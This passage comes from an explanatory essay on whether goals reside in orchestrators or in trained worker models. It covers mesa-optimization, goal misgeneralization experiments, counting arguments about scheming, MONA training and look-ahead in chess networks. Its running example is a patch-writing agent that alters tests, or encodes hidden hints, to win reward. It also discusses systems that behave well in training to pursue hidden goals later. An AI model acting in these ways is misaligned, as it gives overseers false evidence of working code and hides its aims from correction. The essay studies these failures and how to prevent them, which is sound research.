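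Researchers can use MEG to distinguish a goal that a component was given from one of its own, if they choose the right variables. Imagine an orchestrator that asks for a passing test half the time and a failing test the other half. A patch writer that follows these instructions scores 0 for the goal "the test passes", because half of its tests fail, and 0.69 for "the result matches the instruction". A patch writer that always produces passing tests scores 0.69 for the first goal and 0 for the second. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise including the instruction among the variables when a system receives its goal as input.

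A low score means only that there is little evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for reaching a goal region in a small grid while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the region from one square to four, the score for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 18.9, even though the new policy was also optimal. More policies reach an easier goal, so success is weaker evidence that the system is aiming for it. Similarly, passing easy tests is only weak evidence that a patch writer aims to pass them.

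### Hard cases

The table applies the four accounts to simple devices and trained systems. Some verdicts come directly from Dennett, Hubinger and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues. The rest follow from their definitions or from the MEG formula.

| Case | Intentional stance | Internal search | Changed consequences | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No predictive gain | No | No | 0, as it has no options |
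| Thermostat | Barely | No | Only with its designers | High for the set temperature |
| Route planner | Yes | Yes | Depends on how one treats the map | High for the requested destination |
| Frozen trained policy | If a goal predicts it | If it searches | Generally only with its training | High if a goal predicts it |
| Actor-critic learner | Yes, as seeking reward | Yes, while learning | Two agents, or one in a coarser model | High for reward, once trained |

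A thermostat shows the difference between prediction and adaptation. If someone replaced the heater it controls with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with its design process, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler.

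The route planner is harder to classify. If a road closes and the map shows it, the planner chooses another route, which looks like adapting to a change in the effects of driving down that road. But one could equally say it is applying the same fixed function to a new map. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about any fixed policy. Whether the policy is adaptive depends on whether every change of output counts as adaptation or only a change in the rule itself.

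An actor-critic learner is a reinforcement learning system with two parts. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor uses those predictions to choose an action. In the version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the actor's utility is Y, the predicted reward for its chosen action. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward, so it is highest when the prediction is exactly right. If actions start to have different effects, the critic's predictions change, and the actor's choices change only because of the new predictions.

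The critic's utility is the accuracy of its predictions, and the actor's is a high prediction from the critic. Neither has high reward as its utility, but together they seek reward. A coarser model that leaves out the predictions shows a single agent whose utility is reward, and Kenton and colleagues consider both this model and the more detailed one accurate. They warn that modelling the critic as the only agent would lead to the false conclusion that the system is not trying to influence the world. An inspector could therefore describe one component's objective correctly and still be wrong about what the system pursues.

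### What a trained worker owes to its training

Kenton and colleagues say that a policy trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent by itself, but that the policy together with its training process is one. Their reason is that the policy would generally behave differently only if developers retrained it in a different environment. They consider this important because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This conclusion about frozen policies matters most for the localization claim, because developers usually stop changing a worker's weights before they put it to use.

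A frozen worker can still do what training rewarded even if it has no goals, so its lack of goals supports the localization claim less than it might seem to. Suppose developers rewarded a patch writer for passing tests and sometimes failed to notice that it had altered them. The frozen patch writer might keep altering tests even when this gained nothing, just as a thermostat would keep switching on a cooler in a cold room. Its lack of agency would make it less responsive to circumstances, but no safer. To remove the tendency, developers would have to change the training, which does not appear in a diagram of the orchestrator and its workers.

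A language model may also be an exception to the rule about frozen policies. Kenton and colleagues point out that people can learn of changed consequences through language, and a language model can often use a written notice in the same way. If the orchestrator told the patch writer that altered tests would no longer count, the patch writer might change its plan without any change to its weights. It would then pass a test of agency that an ordinary frozen policy fails, so a worker with frozen weights may still be an agent.

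### Swapping the instructions and the workers

The accounts suggest an experiment for the payments example. Engineers would pair each of two orchestrator instructions with each of two patch writers and count how often each combination tampers with the test. One instruction could give the orchestrator the goal of correcting the receipt without changing the charge, and the other the goal of getting the failing test to pass. Everything else should stay the same, including the code, tools and permissions.

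The rates in this table are invented, and assume 200 runs for each combination.

| Orchestrator's instruction | Patch writer A | Patch writer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the receipt without changing the charge | 3% | 41% |
| Get the failing test to pass | 5% | 44% |

Changing the instruction moves the rate by 2 or 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 200 runs. Changing the patch writer moves it by almost 40. If the rate depends on the patch writer and not the instruction, any aim behind the tampering is not in the orchestrator, and rewriting the orchestrator's instructions would do very little to prevent it.

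If both patch writers tampered in about 4% of runs under the first instruction and 40% under the second, the instruction would be the cause, and the localization claim would hold for this behaviour. If only patch writer B tampered, and only when told to get the test to pass, engineers could prevent most of the tampering by changing either component. A rate of 40% for all four combinations would suggest a shared cause, such as the runtime or similar training. Gray Swan's comparison of cheating rates across models resembles a single row of such a table, so it shows the effect of the model but not of the instruction.

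The swap test shows which component causes the tampering, but not whether that component has a goal. Engineers could borrow from the mouse experiment and tell patch writer B that the orchestrator will ignore the visible test and judge the patch by a hidden one. If the tampering stops, passing the visible test was probably only a means of getting B's work accepted. If it continues, B may have passing tests as a goal of its own, or only a habit of editing them. To find out which, engineers could lock the test file. A patch writer with only the habit would have nothing to edit, while one with the goal would look for another way to make the test pass, perhaps by having the code recognise when it is being tested.

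### Differences in ability

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that navigates a grid and warns that ability confounds behaviour-based measures of goals. An agent that keeps failing to reach a goal may still have that goal but lack the skill to reach it. In the payments example, patch writer B may alter the test because it can't find the rounding error, while A finds it easily. The swap test would then make a difference in skill look like a difference in aims.

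Ability can also affect the measured rate of tampering. Patch writer A might have a low rate because it can't tell which file contains the test, or because it alters tests so subtly that nobody notices. A weak patch writer might also fail to understand the difference between the two instructions, in which case its rate would be the same under both even if it had no aim of its own.

Arghal and colleagues describe a measure by Everitt and colleagues of how goal-directed an agent is relative to what it is able to do. Engineers could apply the same idea by locking the test file, measuring how often each patch writer repairs the code honestly, and then running the swap test only on faults that both can nearly always repair. If B still altered the test in 41% of those runs, inability to repair the code would be a poor explanation. The engineers would also need to check that A can edit the test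 when asked to, and have people read a sample of the patches that looked honest.

Some errors would remain, because patch writer B might wrongly believe that the mistake is in the test and correct the test in good faith. Arghal and colleagues cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues that a gap between an agent's internal model of the world and the actual environment limits what anyone can infer about the agent's goals from its behaviour. More runs would make the estimated rates more precise but would not remove that limit.

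### Whether goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Some of their objections to behavioural measures concern cases where choices make no difference. If the grid contains no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese behaves no differently from one wandering at random. The same is true if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is 0 whenever a system's choices cannot affect the utility, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. This matters little in practice, because engineers can choose a task on which the patch writer can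 either repair the code or alter the test.

Describing the goal is harder. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It might or might not want the cheese if it had to wait to eat it. Researchers can always make the description more specific and ask whether the mouse has that goal too. The same problem arises with patch writer B, which might aim to pass tests, to have its work accepted, or to finish quickly.

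Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that compete for the cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the computation needed to find their strategies grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MEG avoids this by treating the rest of the world as if it contained no other agents. The swap test avoids it by fixing the orchestrator's message, so the test cannot reveal goals that develop only as the orchestrator and the patch writer respond to each other.

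The paper also argues that looking inside a system is not enough to identify its goal. Different networks can pursue the same goal through different computations, and a goal may depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse can search for cheese while representing it only as something yellow. In an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks, classifiers trained to identify the task from a network's weights did no better than chance.

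This is weak evidence against looking for goals in activations. Networks trained separately can store the same solution in very different weights, but probes usually use the activations of a single network. Rajcic and Søgaard also criticise *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), which did use activations. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned versions of one language model, scoring some on every token (a word or part of a word) of a text and others on only one or ten. A classifier trained on these versions' activations could also distinguish models scored on every token from those scored on few when the models had learned from a different set of mathematics problems. However, the classifier detected how developers had trained a model, and a model scored on few tokens need not have more of a goal than one scored on all of them. Xu and Rivera connect the result to goals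 by assuming that sparse rewards, such as scores on only a few tokens, favour goal-directed policies.

Dennett gives the best reply to the broader objection. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. But he later added that although people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, the facts about how well it works are "perfectly objective". He accepts that two descriptions of a person's beliefs and desires may sometimes work equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is right. Engineers can accept this because, even if they never settle whether patch writer B wants passing tests or accepted work, on the invented figures anyone who repeats the swap test should find that the tampering follows B.

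Rajcic and Søgaard partly accept this reply. They don't object to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use them only where those assumptions are reasonable. They would rather watch how agents behave in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the agents want. Arghal and colleagues instead recommend combining behavioural tests with evidence about a model's internal representations, partly because a system with a harmful goal might behave well whenever doing so served that goal. If patch writer A behaved well for that reason, its 3% would be misleading.

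The observer still has to decide what to count as one system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and questions whether agents can be told apart from other systems even in principle. Kenton and colleagues also accept that their results depend on the choice of variables. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer that should give correct readings. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the readings, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. If the model omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if it omits the readings, the thermometer becomes the utility.

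Abel and colleagues suggest that usefulness could guide such choices, though they leave open which principle is best. For the payments software, the useful choice depends on what the person making it can change. The shop's engineer can replace patch writer B but cannot retrain it, so treating the tampering as a property of B makes sense. The company that trained B can change how it rewards passing tests, so it has good reason to include the training process in the system it studies.

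## How training for skill could create a goal inside a component

The second premise of the localization claim is that training a component for skill gives it no goals of its own. This can fail when developers reward the wrong behaviour. For example, if they reward a patch writer for passing tests and leave the test files editable, it may learn to edit them. Hubinger and colleagues describe a less obvious failure, in which developers reward exactly the right behaviour and the component still learns to pursue something else.

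Their account depends on the difference between the mesa-objective, which guides a trained model's internal search if it has one, and the base objective, which is what training scores the model on. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a base objective that matches what the developers want, and inner alignment is the problem of getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. Developers can write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever training happened to produce.

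### From good scores to an unplanned objective

The argument that a skilled model could acquire an objective nobody chose has four steps:

1. Training changes a model's weights to improve its score, and takes almost no account of how the model computes its outputs.
2. On varied tasks, a model that searches for a good option each time can score higher than one that relies on stored rules.
3. A search needs a criterion for ranking the options, and that criterion is an objective.
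4. Many objectives lead to equally good outputs on the training tasks, so the model may acquire one that differs from the base objective.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution, which they treat as a training process with reproduction as its base objective. Plants mostly follow responses that evolution selected. People make plans, but their goals are things like food and company rather than reproduction, and some decide not to have children. On the podcast AXRP, Hubinger warned against relying too much on this comparison because people are not machine-learning models.

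The step about varied tasks has a simple mathematical model behind it. Suppose that a model will face N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can apply P bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to halve the set of options. The trained model can do x bits of search whenever it runs, but building that ability uses up f(x) bits of the training. Each situation then receives a total of

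(P − f(x)) / N + x

The first term is what training stores in advance, which must be divided among all N situations. The second is the search, which the model can devote entirely to the situation it is in. For example, suppose P is 1,000 bits, each bit of search uses up 100 bits of training, and the model can do at most 10 bits of search. With 10 situations, stored rules alone provide 100 bits for each, while full search provides only 10. With 1,000 situations, stored rules provide 1 bit for each, while full search still provides 10. Full search provides more than stored rules once there are more than 100 situations.

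Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its least realistic assumption is that no policy helps in more than one situation. A patch writer that has learned how one shop's software rounds tax has learned something useful about the next shop's. Stored rules are therefore useful in more situations than the formula implies, and real tasks may need to be much more varied before search works better than stored rules.

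A worker model that searches does not necessarily have an objective of its own. Search needs a criterion, but the instruction can supply it, as when a route planner receives a destination. Whether the model learns to take its criterion from the instruction or develops a fixed one depends on the training tasks. If the instructions vary and the score depends on following them, a model that writes code patches will do badly if it ignores them. But if every task rewards a passing test, whatever the instruction, the model can do just as well by always aiming for passing tests. It would then have a goal of its own that training had never penalized.

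### Narrow and general workers

Besides variety, pressure toward compact solutions may make mesa-optimizers more likely. A list of every turn in a long maze takes up more space than a short procedure for finding a way through any maze, so training that favours simple models might produce the procedure even if the model trained on only one maze. Tasks that involve people may also encourage search, because a model that can predict people's plans could use the same machinery to make its own. Larger models can hold more complex procedures, and memory allows them to build on intermediate results.

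Other features make mesa-optimizers less likely. If training penalises computing time, stored rules have an advantage over search. Developers can also write a search into the surrounding code, so the model has less need to learn one. The table applies all these features to two workers: a small model trained only to find the line of code that calculates sales tax, and a general patch writer.

| Feature | Effect on mesa-optimizers | Tax-line finder | General patch writer |
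|---|---|---|---|
| Varied tasks | Favours | A few patterns cover most cases | Faults differ from project to project |
| Pressure to be compact | Favours | Little to compress | One search could replace many rules |
| Predicting people | Favours | Hardly needed | Reads requests and code that people wrote |
| Large capacity | Favours | A small network is enough | Usually a large language model |
| Memory | Favours | None needed | Rereads its notes and earlier attempts |
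| Penalty on computing time | Discourages | Costs little | Makes hard repairs worse |
| Search in the surrounding code | Discourages | Unnecessary | The runtime could generate and rank patches |

The first five rows make the general worker the more likely mesa-optimizer. So does the time penalty, because developers have more reason to avoid one that makes hard repairs worse. The last row points the other way, since the patch writer would have less need to learn its own search if the runtime searched among patches. These are hypotheses from theory, not measurements. A time penalty makes search less likely, but it may backfire if a search develops anyway, because it favours an objective that is quick to compute. A patch writer can check whether a test passes much faster than it can work out whether the shop's customers will get correct receipts.

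Training won't necessarily find a search procedure, even when one would score well. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network through many small changes, and half a search procedure may be useless. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect mesa-optimizers only where small changes can reach them through fairly steady improvements.

These considerations apply to the tasks a worker was trained on, which may be far more varied than the tasks it performs. For example, a patch writer that a shop uses only for tax rounding still belongs in the right-hand column if it is a general language model with a narrow prompt.

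### Mesa-optimizers in a chain of services

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could make mesa-optimizers less likely by building many restricted services, as Drexler proposed, instead of one general system. But Drexler also expected services to build other services, and in such a chain a mesa-optimizer could appear in two places:

```
General learner
      |
      v
Service that trains coding tools    <-- possible mesa-optimizer
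      |                                 (intermediate service)
      v
Patch writer                        <-- possible mesa-optimizer
      |                                 (final service)
      v
Repaired software
```

If the patch writer is the mesa-optimizer, this is the ordinary case, and the training process is either the service above it or the whole chain above it. The intermediate service is an optimizer either way, because its job is to search for good coding tools. It is also a mesa-optimizer if training by the general learner gave it an internal search and an objective of its own.

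A mismatch in the intermediate service could do more damage. Suppose the service learned to rank patch writers by how readily programmers accept their patches, because the accepted patches in its training were nearly always the good ones. It would then build patch writers that are good at getting patches accepted. The shop's engineer could replace one patch writer with another from the same service and see no improvement. The service itself might not be part of the system the engineer runs.

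### Objectives that agree in training

Suppose the patch writer's developers score it on whether the tests pass, but make sure every test is sound and lock the test files. The patch writer could then earn a perfect score with any of at least three objectives: working software, passing tests, or a report marked "pass". In training, a patch writer with any of these objectives repairs the code. The table shows what each would lead to in the shop, where conditions differ.

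| Objective | The test file is open | The test itself is wrong | The test report is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working software | Repairs the code | Corrects the test or asks about it | Repairs the code |
| Passing tests | Alters the test if that is easier | Changes correct code to fit the test | Repairs the code |
| A report that says "pass" | Alters the test if that is easier | Changes correct code to fit the test | Alters the report if that is easier |

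Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not everywhere else. They give reasons to expect a model to learn an objective that is only a proxy for the intended one. With a proxy, the model doesn't have to work out how its actions lead to the result developers care about. A proxy may also develop earlier, since a patch writer can benefit from aiming to pass tests before it understands anything about receipts or customers.

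A model's limitations can also hide a bad objective. A patch writer that aims for a "pass" report may repair code properly for months because it can't find where the report is stored. If the shop then gives it a tool for searching the whole file system, it could start editing the report instead, even though its weights and instructions haven't changed.

Developers could respond by unlocking the test files in some training tasks. This would make matters worse unless they also changed the scoring, since a patch writer that altered the tests would get full marks. Suppose developers unlock the files in one task out of 1,000 and give a score of 0 for altering them. A patch writer that always alters unlocked tests still averages 0.999 instead of 1, so ordinary training would do very little to correct it.

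*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a training method for such cases. Regret is the gap between the best possible score in a situation and the score the model gets. Ordinary training raises the average score, while minimax-regret training lowers the largest regret. In the example, the regret on the rare task is 1, so training would concentrate on it. The paper proves that an idealised version of the method prevents this kind of failure and that ordinary training does not. In its experiments, existing versions of the method did better than ordinary training but still failed sometimes. The method also can't help with situations developers never thought to include.

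### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The best-known experiment on this subject used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one training rewarded.

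In another of their games, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest required its own key. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to collect every one. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent usually collected them all before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were worthless. A patch writer could similarly come to pursue passing tests even when doing so no longer serves a purpose.

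The CoinRun agent's actor and critic were trained together on the same reward, for collecting coins, but they learned different proxies for it. The actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to value a particular location.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Mazes required more variety. An agent that had always found cheese in the top-right corner kept going there until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large region. Developers therefore can't assume that the amount of variety that fixes the problem on one task will fix it on another.

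In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens when training has more than one stage, as it does for current language models. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then retrained copies of them on a different object. Afterwards they put each agent in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. The main analysis covered 108 agents and 276 pairs of objects.

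The agents kept their preferences from the first stage through the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. They did not behave erratically or simply pursue the last object they had trained on. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the second object's new features.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which every feature has a value, and training raises the values of the rewarded object's features until their sum reaches a target. In a simplified version, the target is 2 and all features change equally fast. An agent that trains on red crosses ends up with a value of 1 for red and 1 for cross. If it then trains on red rings, the total starts at 1, because red already has a value of 1 and ring has a value of 0. Training adds 0.5 to both, so red ends at 1.5 and ring at 0.5, while cross stays at 1. Given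 a choice between a black cross and a black ring, the agent would pick the cross about 62% of the time, even though it trained on rings most recently.

The full model lets features change at different speeds and affect one another. After Brown and Young fitted it to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. If language models behaved similarly, an earlier preference for passing tests could survive a final round of training on honest repairs. Whether they would is very uncertain, because all the agents shared the same small architecture and learning method, and mazes are much simpler than software.

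None of these agents received instructions either, so the experiments could not compare an agent's own goal with one someone gave it. They show that training can produce agents that skilfully pursue the wrong thing. A worker that follows instructions also has those instructions to guide it, and varying them during training may prevent some of these failures. The experiments measured only behaviour, so they do not show that any of the agents contained a search.

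### Rules without a single objective

Some researchers doubt that trained networks usually have objectives. They think a network is more likely to learn many separate rules that each apply in certain circumstances. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) supports this view with a network trained on mazes with cheese in the top-right part. In some new mazes the network went to the cheese, and in others to the top-right part. Three features of the maze predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which mattered even when the routes were the same length. The network apparently pursued cheese that was close by on the screen.

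Hubinger accepts that many systems work like this. In the 2021 AXRP interview, he guessed that most networks of the time were not mesa-optimizers. His example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. It seemed to be trying to win, but he thought it was probably a "grab bag of heuristics" that training had selected because they led to wins. He also pointed out that behaviour in training isn't enough to distinguish such a system from one that searches, though the two may act very differently in new situations.

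Brown and Young's results fit the idea of separate rules less well. For each agent, they estimated a single score for each object from some of the agent's choices, then used the scores to predict which object it would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. Separate rules could produce such consistent preferences, but nothing in the training required that consistency. Networks may well fall in between, with rules that are specific to certain situations but together favour much the same results.

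In the payments software, a patch writer that tampers with tests may have learned only a rule for loosening comparisons. If so, locking the test file would stop it. The heuristics view therefore gives some reason to expect workers to fail in less inventive ways, but the engineer would still not find the rule in the orchestrator.

### What counting possible goals can show

The last step of the mesa-optimization argument is that many objectives fit the training data. Some researchers also infer that training will probably produce a bad one, because bad ones outnumber good ones. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith made a version of this argument about scheming, which is when an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue a hidden goal later. In his version, almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, while a system that behaves well for the right reasons needs a fairly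 specific goal.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They cite a network that learned to add after training on 992 of 100 million possible addition problems, even though almost every function that gives the right answers to those 992 gives wrong answers to most of the others. Researchers can deliberately produce networks that fit their training data and fail on everything else, but ordinary training avoids them. Counting the possible functions therefore reveals little about which one training will select.

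Defenders of counting reply that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's weights. Different settings can produce the same function, and a simple function leaves many weights free to take any value. Counted this way, simple functions such as addition are common, and the argument no longer implies that networks fail to generalise. One commenter on the essay adds that, for the same reason, counting goals and looking for simple goals amount to the same thing. This answers the objection to counting but does not establish the argument's conclusion, because nobody understands the weights of large networks well enough to count how many settings lead to bad goals.

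*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute to a puzzle about drawing a random chord of a circle. The probability that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the midpoint from the whole disc. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone says how the choice is made. In a reply to a commenter, the author notes that most possible DNA sequences for a creature as clever as a mouse would give it no legs, yet evolution often produces legs. He still thinks counting provides a little evidence, but studying how training selects among goals would provide more.

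That kind of evidence is mixed. When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of training levels, the CoinRun agent could have learned any of many strange rules that fit, but it learned to go for the coin. But the agent also learned "move right", another simple rule, when nothing in training counted against it. The worry about patch writers resembles this second case. It doesn't rely on a vast number of strange goals, because passing tests is a simple aim and is exactly what the score measures. Someone who agrees with Belrose and Pope that scheming is very unlikely can still expect workers to acquire aims like passing tests.

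Belrose and Pope also argue that a system with an internal search may not pursue its search criterion in any broad sense. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans for an operation, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice suit, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. Generating more plans would lead it to odd plans that exploit errors in the estimates, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than to blackmailing the hospital into cancelling surgery. This is a good reason not to assume that every internal criterion becomes a broad goal. But a patch writer that similarly exploited errors in an estimate of whether code was correct would still produce bad patches.

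### Rewarding one step at a time

Developers might prevent long-range objectives by changing what training rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method from Google DeepMind whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for an action includes whatever the agent earns later as a result. An agent can therefore learn to take a step that is only useful because it sets up a later one. MONA rewards each step only for

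r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be. The agent can still learn to take steps that pay off much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would.

One experiment with MONA resembles the payments example. A language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Suppose that thorough tests and trivial ones both earn 0.9, and that the code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Over both steps, thorough tests earn 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 and trivial ones earn 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the first score alone, which is 0.9 either way, so trivial tests have no advantage. In the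 actual experiment, ordinary training did produce trivial tests and poor code. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code, as measured by separate tests it had never seen.

MONA would give an orchestrator some of the control that the localization claim assumes it has. If the orchestrator supplied the approval during training, the patch writer's foresight would come from the orchestrator's judgement and not from a search for later rewards. But the approval must not depend on actual outcomes. In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loans. With ordinary training, it learned to hint at the nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. MONA prevented this, but the hints came back when researchers based the approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model then made. An orchestrator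 that approved each edit based on test results could cause a similar problem.

The method also does nothing about cheating that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their model could still write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the listed answers. Loosening a comparison in a test file also takes only one edit, so MONA would not discourage it unless the overseer noticed. The researchers advise developers to keep steps small enough to judge accurately.

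Even for longer schemes, MONA only removes a reward, and the agent may have other reasons to pursue them. A model may keep a tendency from earlier training, and Brown and Young's results suggest that such a tendency can outlast a later stage. An agent trained with MONA also won't learn excellent strategies that its overseer can't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts at first took for a blunder, and a player trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' cheating. They developed it for later systems, whose plans people might no longer understand well enough to check.

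## Planning inside networks trained to choose moves

Game-playing programs are a good place to check whether training for skill can produce a search inside a component. Their developers often write the search as separate code, so any lookahead in the rest of the program comes from training. The rules are also exact, so researchers can compare a network's activations with the best line of play.

### A network for judgement and a search for looking ahead

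AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe its two parts in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). A neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, p, and a value, v, which estimates the result of the game from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Ordinary code runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations from the current position.

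Each simulation follows one sequence of moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The search favours moves to which the network assigns high probability, moves that led to high values in earlier simulations, and moves it has rarely tried. The network then evaluates the new position, and the search adds this value to the averages for the moves that led there. After the last simulation, the program chooses a move based on how often the search visited each one. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for the program Stockfish, because the network directed the search to promising positions.

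So the network supplies know-how and the search makes the decision. But training weakens this division, because it adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result of the game, π is the share of visits that the search gave each move, and the last term keeps the weights small. The middle term is lowest when p equals π. Suppose the search gave 300 visits to one move and 100 to another. A network that assigns each move 50% gets 0.69 on this term, while one that assigns them 75% and 25% gets 0.56, the minimum. Training therefore rewards the network for predicting, without any search, how hundreds of simulations would divide their visits among the moves. The network could do this by recognising patterns or by looking ahead internally.

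In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured how well the networks in AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero play when they simply choose their most probable move. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with 400 simulations | Puzzles solved without search | Puzzles solved with 400 simulations |
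|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| Leela | 2292 | 2858 | 88.6% | 99.6% |

Search still helps a lot. By the usual Elo formula, Leela with search should take about 96% of the points against its network playing alone. But a network that solves 88.6% of chess puzzles without search is clearly doing something sophisticated. Newer networks are even stronger. *Chessformer* (2026) presents a 191-million-parameter Leela network that plays without search, and reports that full engines using it outperformed fields that included Stockfish in several elite tournaments.

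### Later moves in the Leela network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether an earlier Leela network looks ahead internally when the search is switched off. The network keeps a separate vector of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could check whether information about a future move was stored on the square where the piece would land.

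Both players' moves are counted, so the third move is the network's next move after the opponent's reply. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network finds the sacrifice by looking ahead, its activations on h4 should matter to its choice even though no piece is moving there yet. The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not, because simple patterns were less likely to be enough to solve them.

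For activation patching, the researchers made a small change to each position that greatly affected the network's choice but barely affected the weaker version's. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original run, one square at a time. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 of 15 lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

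The researchers also found how information about future moves travels through the network. Attention heads are parts of a layer that move information between squares, and one head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting one number in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads move information along the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the researchers blocked these heads from carrying information about what the piece could do after the third move, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

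Finally, a probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. The patching results are more important because they show that the network uses this information. Together, the probe and patching results are strong evidence that the part of the engine meant to supply judgement also looks ahead, at least in difficult tactical positions. Jenner and colleagues did not test ordinary positions, or whether the network compares different lines of play.

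In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested the second point on 609 puzzles where the network gave each of two good moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, so its choice apparently depends on the later consequences of both. Cruz also found information about the fifth and seventh moves, though a probe read the seventh poorly.

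The same study found that the mechanism varies with the type of position. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. It also matters more when the line ends in checkmate. Cruz therefore could not determine whether the network plans or has learned sophisticated patterns. The answer makes only a limited difference to the localization claim, because in either case information about a later move affects the present choice inside a component that was supposed to leave lookahead to the search.

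### Solutions that the network finds and discards

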